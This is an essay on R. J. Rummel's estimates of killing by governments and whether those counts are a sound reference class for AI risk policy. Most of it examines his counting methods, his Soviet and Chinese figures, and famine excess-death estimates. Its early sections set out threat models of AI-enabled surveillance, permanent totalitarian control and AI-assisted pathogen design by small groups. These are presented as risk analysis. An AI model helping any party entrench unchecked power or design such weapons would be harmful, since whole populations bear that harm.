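# Killing by governments and killing by non-state groups in the twentieth century as reference classes for AI risk

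## The argument from death tolls and the terms it uses

Governments in the twentieth century killed far more unarmed people than terrorists and rebels did. People who debate AI safety use this contrast to argue about who should control the most capable AI systems. The argument is that, because governments have killed more, rules that keep powerful AI with a government or a few approved companies may cause more deaths than they prevent. Whether this is right depends on how scholars counted the dead and on whether the causes of those deaths will still operate once states and terrorists have advanced AI.

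The best-known figures come from the American political scientist R. J. Rummel, who estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that about 169 million people died in this way between 1900 and 1987. That total includes 518,000 deaths in a row marked "Others", for groups such as international terrorists and domestic guerrillas that Rummel could not assign to any type of regime. The remaining deaths outnumber these by about 326 to one. Rummel called the figures rough and expected later research to differ from them by more than 10 percent, but errors of that size would make little difference to the gap. Even Rummel's low estimate for states, about 72 million in *The Social Field of Democide*, is well over a hundred times the figure for "Others".

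### What the words cover

Rummel calls these killings democide. *Definition of Democide* models the term on murder and defines it as the intentional killing of an unarmed person by government agents acting under government policy or command. A government that causes deaths through reckless disregard for life also commits democide, just as a parent who lets a baby starve commits murder. The term therefore covers deaths in lethal labour camps, in forced deportations, and in famines where officials withhold aid or knowingly make things worse. It also covers deaths from the indiscriminate bombing of cities. It excludes soldiers who die in battle, civilians who die in an attack on a military target, armed rioters, and people whom a court executes for a crime such as murder or treason, unless the government invented the charge. Genocide, in international law, is instead an attempt to destroy a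 national, ethnic, racial or religious group, which a government can commit without killing anyone, for instance by taking away the group's children.

Here, a non-state group is an organised group that is not a government and holds no stable territory. The territorial condition matters because many armed movements govern. In *The Horde of Centi-Kilo Murderers*, Rummel used the term quasi-state for a group that rules a fairly stable area without recognition from other states, and treated tax collection or conscription as evidence of such rule. The Chinese communists before 1949 and the Renamo guerrillas of Mozambique qualified. The Algerian rebels who fought France from 1954 to 1962 did not, because they never held a defined territory for long. A movement can therefore shift from the non-state category to the government category by gaining and holding territory, even if its aims and leaders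 stay the same.

The matching distinction for AI is between AI misuse, meaning the use of AI by individuals or non-state groups to cause mass harm, and AI-enabled state abuse, meaning the use of AI by a government, or by people who have seized one, to kill, repress or permanently dominate a population. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) draws nearly the same line between "bottom-up" misuse by citizens and "top-down" misuse by those in charge, though it counts corporations among the latter. Much of the dispute concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, whereas a company that offers a model only through its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model.

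Limits on access can concentrate power because a rule that keeps a capability from most people still leaves it with some. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures like requiring AI companies to offer their strongest models only through cloud services and to screen their customers, and using export controls to keep advanced chips from rivals. Such measures give the companies that hold the weights, and the officials who decide who gets access, a tool that their competitors and critics lack. Officials who want to catch evaders also gain a reason to monitor everyone's computer use. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that governments trying to keep AI with "a trusted minority" could overcorrect and open the way to lasting totalitarian rule. Measures differ in how much they concentrate power. Customer screening does so less than a state monopoly on the strongest models would, and testing wastewater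 for new pathogens, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend, barely affects who has AI.

### The argument and its opposite

The argument against such limits has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the twentieth century, states killed far more unarmed people than non-state groups did.
2. The difference reflects a lasting feature of concentrated power.
3. Advanced AI leaves that feature in place or strengthens it.
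4. The safety measures in question increase concentrated power by enough to matter.
5. So those measures risk more deaths than they prevent.

Only the first of these is a matter of counting. The claim about concentrated power is causal, and it is Rummel's own: "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely", Rummel wrote in *20th Century Democide*. The theory is that an unchecked ruling elite can act on its whims, and that ethnic hatred, ideology and the like then make mass killing more likely. Rummel based this on differences among governments, not on the gap between states and terrorists. Democratic regimes accounted for 2 million deaths, authoritarian ones for 29 million and totalitarian ones for 138 million. The ratio of 326 to one, by itself, shows only that governments kill more than guerrilla bands do. That fits the theory that unchecked power kills, but it fits equally well with the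 explanation that an organisation with an army, prisons and railways can kill more people than one without them.

Rummel wanted power to be restricted and checked, which is a narrower position than general suspicion of the state. On his view, a government that faces a free press and a real opposition is much less dangerous than one that doesn't. A safety rule in a country with those checks adds danger to the extent that it weakens them, or creates powers that whoever removes them later could use.

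The third premise has a fairly concrete mechanism. Past dictators needed very large numbers of willing officials, informers and soldiers, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI would let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without them. Dictatorships have also tended to be weakest when the dictator dies, and an AI system that carried on the ruler's programme would remove that weakness.

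There is a hole between the premises and the conclusion, though. The conclusion compares deaths caused with deaths prevented, while the premises about AI and about safety measures deal only with the state's side of the ledger. What matters for a decision is added risk: the change in expected harm that a particular policy causes, as distinct from the total harm of a kind. To reach the conclusion one must also assume that non-state groups with advanced AI will go on killing about as few people as they did without it, or at least that access limits would do little to stop them. The small historical figure for terrorists and guerrillas looks like support for the assumption of small tolls. The people who want to restrict access deny that it is, and their argument has the same shape:

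1. Non-state groups killed comparatively few people mainly because they lacked the means, and some of them wanted to kill many more.
2. Advanced AI gives far more people the missing means, above all expert knowledge.
3. Some of the weapons this knowledge puts within reach, contagious pathogens especially, spread without further effort by the attacker, so that a small group could kill on the scale of a state.
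4. Limits on access keep dangerous capabilities from enough of these people to matter.
5. So the old toll of non-state groups is a poor guide to the future, and dropping the limits risks more deaths than it prevents.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the danger with the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to the paper, they wanted to bring about the end of the world, so they achieved far less than they intended. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They reason that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, and that AI assistants could multiply that number by orders of magnitude.

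Strict proportionality is a strong assumption. It would hold if the newcomers were about as likely as today's experts to want mass death and lacked only the knowledge. If the main obstacle is laboratory practice, materials, or the patience to keep a conspiracy together for years, a tenfold increase in the number of people with the knowledge raises the risk by much less than tenfold. The risk could also rise more than tenfold, because long scientific training may filter out people with murderous aims, and a tool that replaces the training would remove that filter.

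One can take both dangers seriously, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. They want to restrict access to the most dangerous systems and place strong checks on whoever controls them. Both arguments start from the fact that states killed more people than non-state groups did. The arguments differ on why non-state groups killed so few, and on how much a given safety measure changes either danger.

### How people use the tolls

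In practice, people who cite the tolls tend to draw narrower conclusions. For example, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains why someone might work on preventing a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia. It states that totalitarian regimes "killed over 100 million people in less than 100 years", though its opening gives a more careful estimate of tens of millions, "perhaps over 100 million", for a list of events that runs from the Holocaust to the Great Leap Forward. The profile uses the toll to argue that if regimes that survived for a few years or decades did this much harm, one that survived for centuries could do much more.

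So 80,000 Hours uses the death toll to measure severity and estimates the probability separately. It puts the chance that technology makes permanent rule possible at 25 percent, the chance that someone then tries to establish it at 25 percent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 5 percent. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the three estimates are guesses, and none of them is based on the historical death count.

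The profile makes no comparison with terrorists. 80,000 Hours accepts that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to stop bad actors from misusing powerful technology, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions responsible, and is unsure how to balance the two risks. This supports the premise that AI increases the danger from concentrated power, and raises the possibility that safety measures concentrate it. The profile does not conclude that the measures do more harm than good. The closest it comes to quantifying the link between centralisation and tyranny is a set of estimates quoted from the economist Bryan Caplan. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and rises to 25 percent if it shrinks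 to one. These estimates are one person's judgement, and they concern the merging of countries, which is a much bigger change than a licensing rule for AI.

In online discussion of AI safety, the tolls also appear in a longer list that reaches back before the twentieth century: 35 to 118 million for the Second World War, 40 to 80 million for the Mongol conquests, 14 to 80 million for Mao, 20 to 30 million for the Taiping Rebellion, and 9 to 43 million for Stalin. The argument drawn from this list is that rulers needed people to grow food, run factories and fight wars, which gave even a dictator's subjects some leverage. A government with AI workers, police and soldiers would have less reason to keep its people content or alive. On this view, AI should answer to people and shared norms regardless of who holds office, and campaigns to pause AI should cover military and intelligence work as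 well. This is the bluntest version of the premise that AI strengthens state power, but it is not an argument against safety measures, since a pause that bound armies and spy agencies would go further than most of the measures now in dispute.

The longer list is also unusable for the comparison with terrorists, because its entries don't measure the same thing as Rummel's 518,000. The list mixes soldiers who died in battle with victims of famine and massacre, and the toll for a civil war such as the Taiping Rebellion includes the dead on both sides.

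### Which past cases count

Each of these uses takes past cases as a guide to a new one. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how severely, the outcome occurred in it. Rummel counted 432 state regimes between 1900 and 1987, of which 141 committed some democide, a base rate of about one in three. That rate depends on counting by regime. Imperial Germany, the Weimar Republic and Hitler's Germany are three separate cases, and Russia had three regimes in 1917 alone. Counting by country would give a different rate.

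A deeper difficulty is that any case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about people who slipped into a rodeo without paying. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 0.1 if he is judged as a former Boy Scout and 0.33 if he is judged as a Canadian. Both figures are correct as frequencies, and neither class contains the other, so the rule "use the more specific class" does not help.

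Reichenbach's advice for such cases was to gather data on the overlap, which here would mean other Canadian former Boy Scouts, and there are none. For states or terrorists with advanced AI, the overlap covers only a few years of history. Redefining probability does not help either. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argued that the problem also arises, in other forms, for people who understand probability as something other than frequency, such as a degree of belief. Roth and Tolbert offer a solution for forecasters who make many predictions of the same kind. If two statistical models disagree about a large share of hospital patients, the outcomes for those patients will show that at least one of the models is wrong. A civilisation acquires advanced AI only once, so there is no such pool of outcomes to check against.

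The remaining question is whether the members of a class share the causes that produce the outcome. Roth and Tolbert tell how a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a member of the club, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race carried some statistical information about who was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not. Attendants wear uniforms because of their job, and once one knows whether a person is wearing one, race adds nothing. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called a good class "homogeneous", meaning roughly that no further relevant fact would split it into parts with different rates of the outcome.

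A sect that uses AI to design a virus belongs to the class of non-state attacks, where the typical toll is small, and also to the class of contagious outbreaks, where the toll can reach millions. The better guide depends on what held earlier attackers back. If it was ignorance, AI removes a cause of the low tolls, and the record of past attacks loses much of its value. If it was the difficulty of laboratory work or the rarity of people who want mass death, much of that record still applies. The record of killing by governments is likewise more useful when the causes of past killing are still present. Rummel blamed unchecked power, which AI could plausibly increase, but also observed that most democides took place during or after war or revolution, which gave them cover. A government that acquires advanced AI in peacetime, with its courts and newspapers still working, shares some of those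 causes and lacks others.

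## How Rummel counted killing by governments

In earlier books, Rummel had argued that democracies never fight one another and have less internal violence than other states. In 1986 he set out to learn whether they also murder fewer people. Nobody had comparable figures for enough governments to test this, so he compiled his own with a grant from the United States Institute of Peace (Rummel 1997, *Statistics of Democide*). The figures only had to be accurate enough to distinguish governments that killed thousands from governments that killed millions. Much of the trouble with them arises because people quote his total to the nearest million, which requires far more accuracy.

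### What the definition takes in

Besides deliberate killing, democide includes deaths from reckless disregard for life, which Rummel treats as intention in practice.

The intended killings include those that target people for their religion, race, class or politics, or for being related to such people. They also include massacres of prisoners, the deliberate targeting of noncombatants in war, and killing by quota. Soviet and Vietnamese communist officials sometimes ordered local units to kill a set number of "enemies of the people" and let the units choose the victims. Seizing a whole harvest and leaving the farmers to starve also counts as intended killing. The clauses on recklessness cover deaths in camps, deportations and famines, as well as deaths from medical experiments, torture, and looting or rape that commanders condone.

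Rummel counts killings by death squads and gangs if a government arms, approves or tolerates them. He does not count the deaths of civilians who are caught in crossfire, who willingly carry weapons for troops, or who are in a school that a bomber hits because of a navigation error.

The legal definition of genocide leaves out people whom governments kill for political reasons, and Rummel and the political scientist Barbara Harff independently coined "politicide" for such killing. Neither term covers the prisoners of war whom the Japanese army worked to death, so Rummel wanted a broader one, "democide". The political scientist Benjamin Valentino, in *Final Solutions* (2004), uses "mass killing" for the intentional killing of a massive number of noncombatants, which he defines as at least 50,000 deaths within five years. Democide has no minimum number of deaths, so it includes even a single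 political murder.

Rummel also separated democide from war deaths, which he defined as deaths in battle or from disease and famine caused by the fighting. He complained that the usual figure of 40 to 60 million dead in the Second World War mixes the two. By his count, about 15 million people died in battle and other military action, and governments murdered tens of millions more during the same years.

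### Bombing, blockade and labour camps

The Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities is a hard case for this boundary. Rummel had no analogy from ordinary murder, so he used the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Article 51 of Protocol I forbids treating a city that contains several separate military targets as one target. By that rule the firebombing of Hamburg and Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were democide, while civilian deaths in a raid on a munitions plant were not. States adopted the protocols in 1977, three decades after the raids, but Rummel applied them to every government, whether or not it had signed them. One colleague wrote to him, distressed that he had counted these deaths against the United States.

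He treated the largely British food blockade of Germany and its allies from 1914 to 1919 the same way, because it starved civilians indiscriminately. The blockade and the bombing of German cities make up most of the 816,000 deaths he attributes to the United Kingdom. That total is about 40 percent of all the killing he attributes to democracies. Excluding blockade and area bombing as acts of war would therefore greatly reduce the democracies' toll but barely change the dictatorships'. Although Rummel admired democracy, his definition makes democracies look worse in these cases.

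Labour camps raise a different difficulty, because Soviet officials wanted their prisoners to work and lost that work when the prisoners died. Rummel still counts the deaths, arguing that somebody who locks a girl in a house, works her to exhaustion and watches her starve has murdered her, however useful she was alive. This moral judgement is easy to accept, but to count the deaths a historian has to know how many people passed through the camps and how many of them died there. Rummel attributes 39.5 million deaths to Soviet camps, nearly two-thirds of his Soviet total and almost a quarter of his world total.

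### From published estimates to a total

Rummel collected almost 8,200 estimates from more than a thousand sources. He included propaganda, such as communist publications on American atrocities in Vietnam and official Iraqi figures for Kurdish dead, because he wanted the lowest and highest numbers that anyone on either side had put forward. For each regime he sorted the estimates by period and by kind of killing, such as executions, prison deaths or disappearances, and reduced each set to a low and a high. He added up the lows to get a low for the regime, and the highs to get a high. He then chose a "most probable" figure in between, guided by the events themselves and by specialists whose work he could read in English. For Ferdinand Marcos's rule in the Philippines, he settled on 15,000 dead, within a range of 10,000 to 25,000. He did this for 218 regimes and groups, including some that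 were not recognised states, and his calculations fill more than 18,100 rows of tables.

The People's Republic of China shows the procedure on a larger scale. Rummel (2005), in *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*, broke his original estimate down by period:

| Period | "Most probable" deaths |
|---|---|
| 1949–53, consolidation of communist rule | 8,427,000 |
| 1954–58, collectivisation | 7,474,000 |
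| 1959–63, leaving out the famine itself | 10,729,000 |
| 1964–75, Cultural Revolution | 7,731,000 |
| 1976–87, liberalisation | 874,000 |

These add up to 35,235,000, which differs from the published figure of 35,236,000 because of rounding. Each period's toll is also a sum. Rummel attributes 4.5 million deaths to the land reform of 1949 to 1953, a little over half of that period's toll. He attributes only 1.6 million of the 7.7 million deaths from 1964 to 1975 to the Cultural Revolution itself.

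Rummel's figure of 35,236,000 looks exact only because it is a sum of other estimates. His range for the same regime runs from 5,999,000 to 102,671,000. Colleagues urged him to round his figures, but he left them unrounded so that readers could trace each one back to his appendices. He chose the middle value of about 35 million because his reading persuaded him of it, not by applying a formula to the range, and he described such values as subjective probabilities. The midpoint of the range is about 54 million, and the geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by large factors, is about 25 million.

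Rummel's low estimates for all states add up to about 72 million deaths, and his high estimates to about 341 million. Either total would be right only if the estimates at that end of the range were correct for every regime. If the errors in his middle estimates were independent, those that were too high would partly cancel those that were too low. The uncertainty of a sum of independent items grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred regimes with equal death tolls, each uncertain by 50 percent, would give a total uncertain by about 5 percent.

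Rummel's total gets little of this benefit. Four regimes make up three-quarters of it, and the sum of four equal items with independent errors of 50 percent still has an error of 25 percent. China alone accounts for more than a third of the gap between 72 and 341 million. The errors are probably not independent either, since one person chose all the middle values, with the same habits and often from the same kinds of source. So the wide range is less excessive than it looks.

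The method rests on one assumption, which Rummel stated openly. He assumed that the lowest estimates for a regime are very unlikely to add up to more than the true number killed, and the highest to less. This is reasonable where the published estimates scatter around the true number. It fails if the records were secret and everyone guessed high, or if so few people tried to count that even the highest estimates are too low.

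### Results by type of government

Of the 169.2 million deaths in Rummel's total, the Soviet Union accounts for 61.9 million, the People's Republic of China for 35.2 million, Nazi Germany for 20.9 million and Nationalist China under Chiang Kai-shek for about 10.1 million. Together these four regimes make up 128.2 million. Rummel then sorted all the regimes by how much power their rulers held:

| Type of regime | Total deaths (millions) | Own people (millions) | Foreigners (millions) | Average share of population killed per year |
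|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.01% |
| Authoritarian | 28.7 | 26.1 | 2.6 | 0.21% |
| Totalitarian | 138.0 | 103.2 | 34.8 | 0.40% |

In Rummel's scheme, an authoritarian ruler allows no competition for office but leaves institutions such as churches and businesses some independence, while a totalitarian ruler controls those too. The last column adjusts for population, which matters because the Soviet Union and China had very large ones. Totalitarian regimes killed almost five times as many people as authoritarian regimes in total, but only about twice as many as a yearly share of the population. The gap between democracies and all other regimes depends much less on population size.

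*Rudy Rummel*, an appraisal from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quotes Rummel's conclusion that "democracies don't murder their citizens". His own table lists 159,000 citizens killed by democracies, about 90 percent of them in Spain during its civil war, in India, and in Peru during its war with the Shining Path guerrillas. But more than 90 percent of the people democracies killed were foreigners. Rummel lists deaths from bombing and blockade, the massacres of Filipinos during the American conquest, the British concentration camps in South Africa, and the French killing of Algerians.

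Rummel did not think these cases counted against his theory. He argued that in each one, officials acted in secret, behind censorship, and with wartime authority that nobody could check. The British government, for example, told the House of Commons that its bombers were attacking military targets when the policy was to hit workers' homes. In *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, Rummel calls these unchecked parts of democratic states "islands of Power". The explanation is plausible for the bombing, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every killing by a democracy is attributed to some unchecked part of the state, none can be evidence against the theory. The idea is still useful in the argument about AI, as a reason to look less at whether a country holds elections and more at whether anyone outside the agency that runs a powerful system can see what it does.

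### The later totals and the Congo

People quote at least five different totals under Rummel's name.

| Total (millions) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 169 | The 1994 count, for 1900 to 1987 |
| 174 | The same count carried on to 1999 |
| 212 | 174 million plus 38 million for Mao's famine |
| 262 | 212 million plus 50 million for European colonies |
| 272 | A book of 2007, without a clear derivation |

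In November 2005 Rummel added the 38 million famine deaths because a new biography of Mao had convinced him that the starvation was intentional. Two weeks later he added deaths in the colonies. The 212 million is his total between those two announcements. The History of Information page *"Death by Government" 1900-1987 = 212 Million* wrongly gives it as the number of people killed by their own governments by 1987. The total builds on a figure that runs to 1999, and the 1994 count already included 39 million foreigners. Rummel printed both 212 and 272 million in *The Blue Book of Freedom* (2007). The 272 million is ten million more than the 262 million he had reached by adding the colonies. That difference equals his estimate for the Congo, which the 262 million already includes, so it may be a double count.

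The Congo changed Rummel's mind about the colonies. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a private possession from 1885 until the Belgian state took it over in 1908, and his agents forced the inhabitants to work under threat of beating, mutilation and death. The killings were democide by Rummel's definition, but mostly not genocide, because the agents killed in order to exploit the population and had no plan to destroy it as a group. In German South West Africa, by contrast, the Germans tried to exterminate the Herero after a revolt and killed about 55,000 of them by Rummel's estimate. Historians of genocide wrote a great deal about the Herero but very little about the Congo.

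Rummel had missed it too. His original tables contained only a low estimate of 25,000 deaths for the Congo Free State, and 870,000 for all European colonies in Africa and Asia. In 2005 he put the Congo alone at 10 million, four hundred times his original estimate for it. He had earlier argued in *The Social Field of Democide* that killing in the hundreds of thousands is too horrendous to stay hidden or overlooked for long, so he estimated that unrecorded democides would add at most 400,000 deaths to the world total. The Congo shows that this estimate was far too low. The killing there was never secret, since Mark Twain, Joseph Conrad and Booker T. Washington had all campaigned against it and legislatures had debated it.

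Rummel's new figure, 10 million, comes from the journalist Adam Hochschild and covers 1885 to 1920, so part of it belongs to the nineteenth century and part to the years after Leopold had given up control. Other estimates differ widely. Roger Casement, the British consul who investigated the Congo, reported in 1904 that as many as 3 million people had died since 1888. Later writers gave 5 million, 5 to 8 million, 10 million and 21.5 million. The largest of these numbers are estimates of how far the population fell, and nobody had taken a census at the start. A fall in population also includes children who were never born and people who died in epidemics, only some of which forced labour made worse.

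Rummel estimated deaths in the remaining colonies by analogy. He argued that every European power used forced labour, and that forced labour always causes deaths from beatings, terror and deprivation. He compared colonial Africa to a giant gulag in which each colony was a separate camp, though he thought the British were the least brutal rulers. Excluding the Congo, his estimate leaves about 40 million deaths spread over all the other colonies, and the announcement gives neither a range nor a breakdown for them. Critics could follow the procedure behind his earlier totals line by line. The 50 million is a guess at deaths those totals did omit, and the totals of 262 and 272 million are less reliable because they include it.

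### Two checks against better records

Tomislav Dulić, a historian of mass killing in the Balkans, followed Rummel's procedure line by line for Yugoslavia. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), he argues that Rummel's estimates for Josip Broz Tito's communist government rest largely on "hearsay and unscholarly claims", often from highly biased authors. One of these authors, Ivo Omrčanin, had served in the foreign ministry of Croatia's wartime fascist state, which Tito's Partisans fought and defeated. Dulić also traces how such material affected the middle values Rummel used in his statistics, and compares the results with demographic research.

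The Yugoslav government claimed in 1946 that the war had killed 1,706,000 people. The statistician Bogoljub Kočović reduced this to 1,014,000 in 1985, and the demographer Vladimir Žerjavić arrived at 1,027,000 in 1989. Both of these lower figures include soldiers. *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide* suggests that the Croatian fascists may have murdered some 655,000 people, and Rummel elsewhere attributes another 600,000 wartime murders to the Partisans. Together these make 1,255,000, which is more than either scholar's total for the whole war, even though it leaves out deaths in battle and the victims of the Germans and of the Serbian royalists, the Chetniks. Foreign prisoners, whom a study of Yugoslav losses would leave out, explain little of the excess, since Rummel's table has only about 85,000 foreigners among the victims of Tito's government.

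Rummel answered in the same journal. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) maintains that Rummel avoided the central question of how to judge sources. The two also disagreed on whether conclusions about one country could apply to the other 217 cases. Dulić thought they might, because he was criticising a method that Rummel had used everywhere.

Dulić has the better argument on this point. Rummel's defence for using propaganda was that he wanted it for the ends of the range and did not believe it. But he used the middle value in his totals and statistical tests, and if both ends come from partisan sources, the middle value has to be based on better evidence. For Yugoslavia, better evidence existed by 1989, five years before *Death by Government* appeared.

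Rummel's Soviet figure is much further off, and it affects his total much more. He published his Soviet estimates in 1990, just as historians were gaining access to the records of the secret police and the camps. In *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-war Years* (1993), J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and Viktor Zemskov used these records to count about 786,000 death sentences for political crimes between 1930 and 1953, some 682,000 of them in 1937 and 1938. They also counted about 1.05 million deaths in the labour camps between 1934 and 1953. Including deaths from the early 1930s and in the separate labour colonies brings the deaths in custody to roughly 1.6 million.

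For the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938, Rummel's estimate of one million is not far from the archival count of executions. His estimate of 39.5 million for the camps is about twenty-five times the archival count of camp deaths. The archival count is incomplete, because camps released prisoners who were close to death, people died in transit and in exile settlements, and Rummel's period begins in 1917. But even if the records missed two deaths for every one they contain, the toll would be about 5 million. The camp estimate probably differs more from the archives because outsiders had to multiply a guess at the number of prisoners by a guess at the yearly death rate. If the first guess was twice too high and the second three times too high, the estimated toll would be six times too high.

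Klas-Göran Karlsson and Michael Schoenhals, who reviewed research on communist crimes for a Swedish government agency in 2008, dismissed Rummel's 61.9 million as speculative and reported that historians had widely accepted the lower archival figures for prisoners. The Holocaust historian Yehuda Bauer argued that cutting the numbers by 10, 20 or even 30 percent would not affect Rummel's general conclusions. That is true, but the camp figure would have to be cut by something like 90 percent, so it is wrong even as an order of magnitude, which is how Rummel asked readers to take his numbers.

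The Soviet toll remains large even so. The archival counts leave out the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed millions, and Rummel counts 5 million of those deaths, in Ukraine, as intentional. Replacing only his figure for the camps with the archival one would still leave a Soviet total of more than 20 million.

### What stricter counts leave standing

Harff had some sympathy for Rummel's work. She had learned about factor analysis, one of his main statistical tools, from his dissertation, and the idea that democracies keep the peace made sense to her in theory. But her 1996 review of *Death by Government* objected that his historical sources could rarely yield reliable figures, and that pooling so many estimates let bad ones dilute good ones. She later pointed out that scholars who compare many countries are looking for patterns and do not need an exact toll for each.

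Her own data reflect that choice. Harff listed genocides and politicides since 1955 for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the United States government. A case qualifies only if a government, or a rival authority in a civil war, pursues a sustained policy of destroying a particular group. The data give each year's deaths as a range instead of a single number. Jay Ulfelder and Valentino, in *Assessing Risks of State-Sponsored Mass Killing* (2008), included any episode since 1945 in which state agents intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a distinct group. The Targeted Mass Killing dataset, which Charles Butcher, Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers 1946 to 2017 and counts killings by those who intend to destroy a group or make it fear for its survival.

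These rules exclude much of what Rummel counted. A labour camp that worked people of all kinds to death may not qualify, because its victims did not form a group that anyone set out to destroy. The difference was already visible in 1988, when Harff and her colleague Ted Robert Gurr put the victims of genocide and politicide since the Second World War at no more than 16 million. Rummel objected that this was less than half of what he attributed to communist China alone. They disagreed partly about definitions and partly about evidence. Because the total depends so heavily on both, it is best quoted with its definition.

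There is no corrected figure to replace Rummel's 169 million, though. The newer datasets all begin after 1945, so they leave out Hitler's killing and most of Stalin's, and only one earlier writer, Gil Elliot in 1972, had attempted a comparable count for the century. Replacing only the Soviet camp deaths with even a high estimate from the archives lowers the total to about 135 million. The Chinese figure remains uncertain by tens of millions in either direction.

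Rummel's ranking of governments is more reliable than his totals. He tested it on 214 state regimes, 141 that had committed democide and 73 others that he picked for variety. He used the logarithm of each death toll, so a figure ten times too high moved a regime only one step up the scale. He calculated a correlation of 0.50 between a regime's power over society and the number of its own people it killed. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two have in common, which is about a quarter. That is a substantial link, but other causes and errors in the data account for the remaining three-quarters.

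The ranking also holds without the Soviet Union, since the other totalitarian regimes killed about 76 million people, compared with 29 million for authoritarian ones. Harff's statistical work is consistent with Rummel's finding about democracy. In her 2003 model, autocratic rule was one of six conditions that made genocide or politicide more likely once a state was in crisis.

The most serious challenge to the ranking comes from Rummel's own revision of the colonial death toll. His table of regime types included only 870,000 colonial deaths, and he later added 50 million. Leopold ruled the Congo as an absolute monarch, so those deaths need not count against Belgian democracy. But Britain, France, the Netherlands and, after 1908, Belgium had elected parliaments while they ran many of the other colonies. If such governments were responsible for only a fifth of the added deaths, the democracies'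 toll would rise from 2 million to 12 million. Rummel again answered that colonial officials ruled in secret and without checks. That may well be right, but it limits what the ranking can show. Democracies have rarely murdered large numbers of their own citizens, but their record is much worse, and much less certain, for people who lived under their power and could not vote.

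## Which famine deaths count as killing by the state

Rummel had estimated that China's famine of 1958 to 1962 killed 27 million people, but he didn't count any of these deaths as killing by the state. After he decided that Mao Zedong had known about the starvation, he added 38 million famine deaths to his count. A single famine can therefore add tens of millions of deaths to a government's record, or none, depending on what one thinks its leaders knew.

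### Why Rummel changed his mind

Rummel explained the change in a mass email. In his original account, the famine began with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to catch up with Western industry, which forced almost all peasants to give up their land and tools and live in communes. Local managers feared punishment for missing their quotas, so they greatly exaggerated their harvests. Leaders in Beijing believed the reports and thought they could export grain without starving anyone. When travelling officials reported hunger in some places, they sent investigators, who found mass starvation. The government then stopped exporting food and began to import it. Rummel therefore concluded at first that Mao's policies had caused the famine but that Mao had not murdered its victims.

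*Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, changed Rummel's mind by persuading him that Mao had known about the starvation from the beginning, did not care, and tried to take still more food until a meeting of 7,000 party officials overruled him. Rummel also replaced his own estimate of the deaths with the biography's 38 million.

Rummel's change from counting none of the deaths to counting all of them is hard to reconcile with his own definition. He allows that deaths may be democide if high officials let lethal conditions continue and give no public warning, and his example is the Ethiopian famines of the 1970s. By that rule, some of the Chinese deaths could have counted even on his original account, since officials had heard of local starvation before the exports stopped. He also took a single number from one popular book, whereas he usually chose a value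 within a range.

He probably also counted some people twice. His earlier total for China already included 10.7 million deaths between 1959 and 1963 from causes other than the famine. An estimate of excess deaths covers all deaths above the normal number, whatever the cause, so the 38 million should already include most of the people whom officials beat or worked to death in those years.

### Estimating the number of dead

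Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected at normal mortality rates. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian collected Soviet records for *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (2024). In those records, about 18 of every 1,000 people in Ukraine died in an ordinary year and about 60 died in 1933. The excess of 42 per 1,000 amounts to about 1.2 million deaths in a population of 29.6 million.

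The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Total Direct Famine Losses in Ukraine by Region, 1932-1934* gives 3.9 million deaths, more than three times as many. It also covers 1932 and 1934, but 1933 was by far the deadliest year, so the extra years account for little of the difference. Most of it comes from deaths that local offices never registered, which demographers estimate by comparing the registers with censuses.

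Estimates of China's famine deaths depend as much on the assumed normal death rate as on the missing records. Chang and Halliday took 10.3 deaths per 1,000 as normal and used rates of 12.0, 14.5, 43.4 and 28.3 for 1958 to 1961. Those rates add up to 98.2 deaths per 1,000 people, 57 more than the 41.2 expected. In a population of about 660 million, that comes to 37.6 million excess deaths, the figure Rummel adopted.

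If the normal rate was really 15, correcting only the baseline raises expected deaths to 60 per 1,000 and lowers the excess to about 25 million. But officials may have recorded a normal rate of only 10.3 because they failed to register almost a third of all deaths, and in that case they probably missed at least as large a share during the famine. Correcting the famine years in the same proportion raises the excess to about 55 million.

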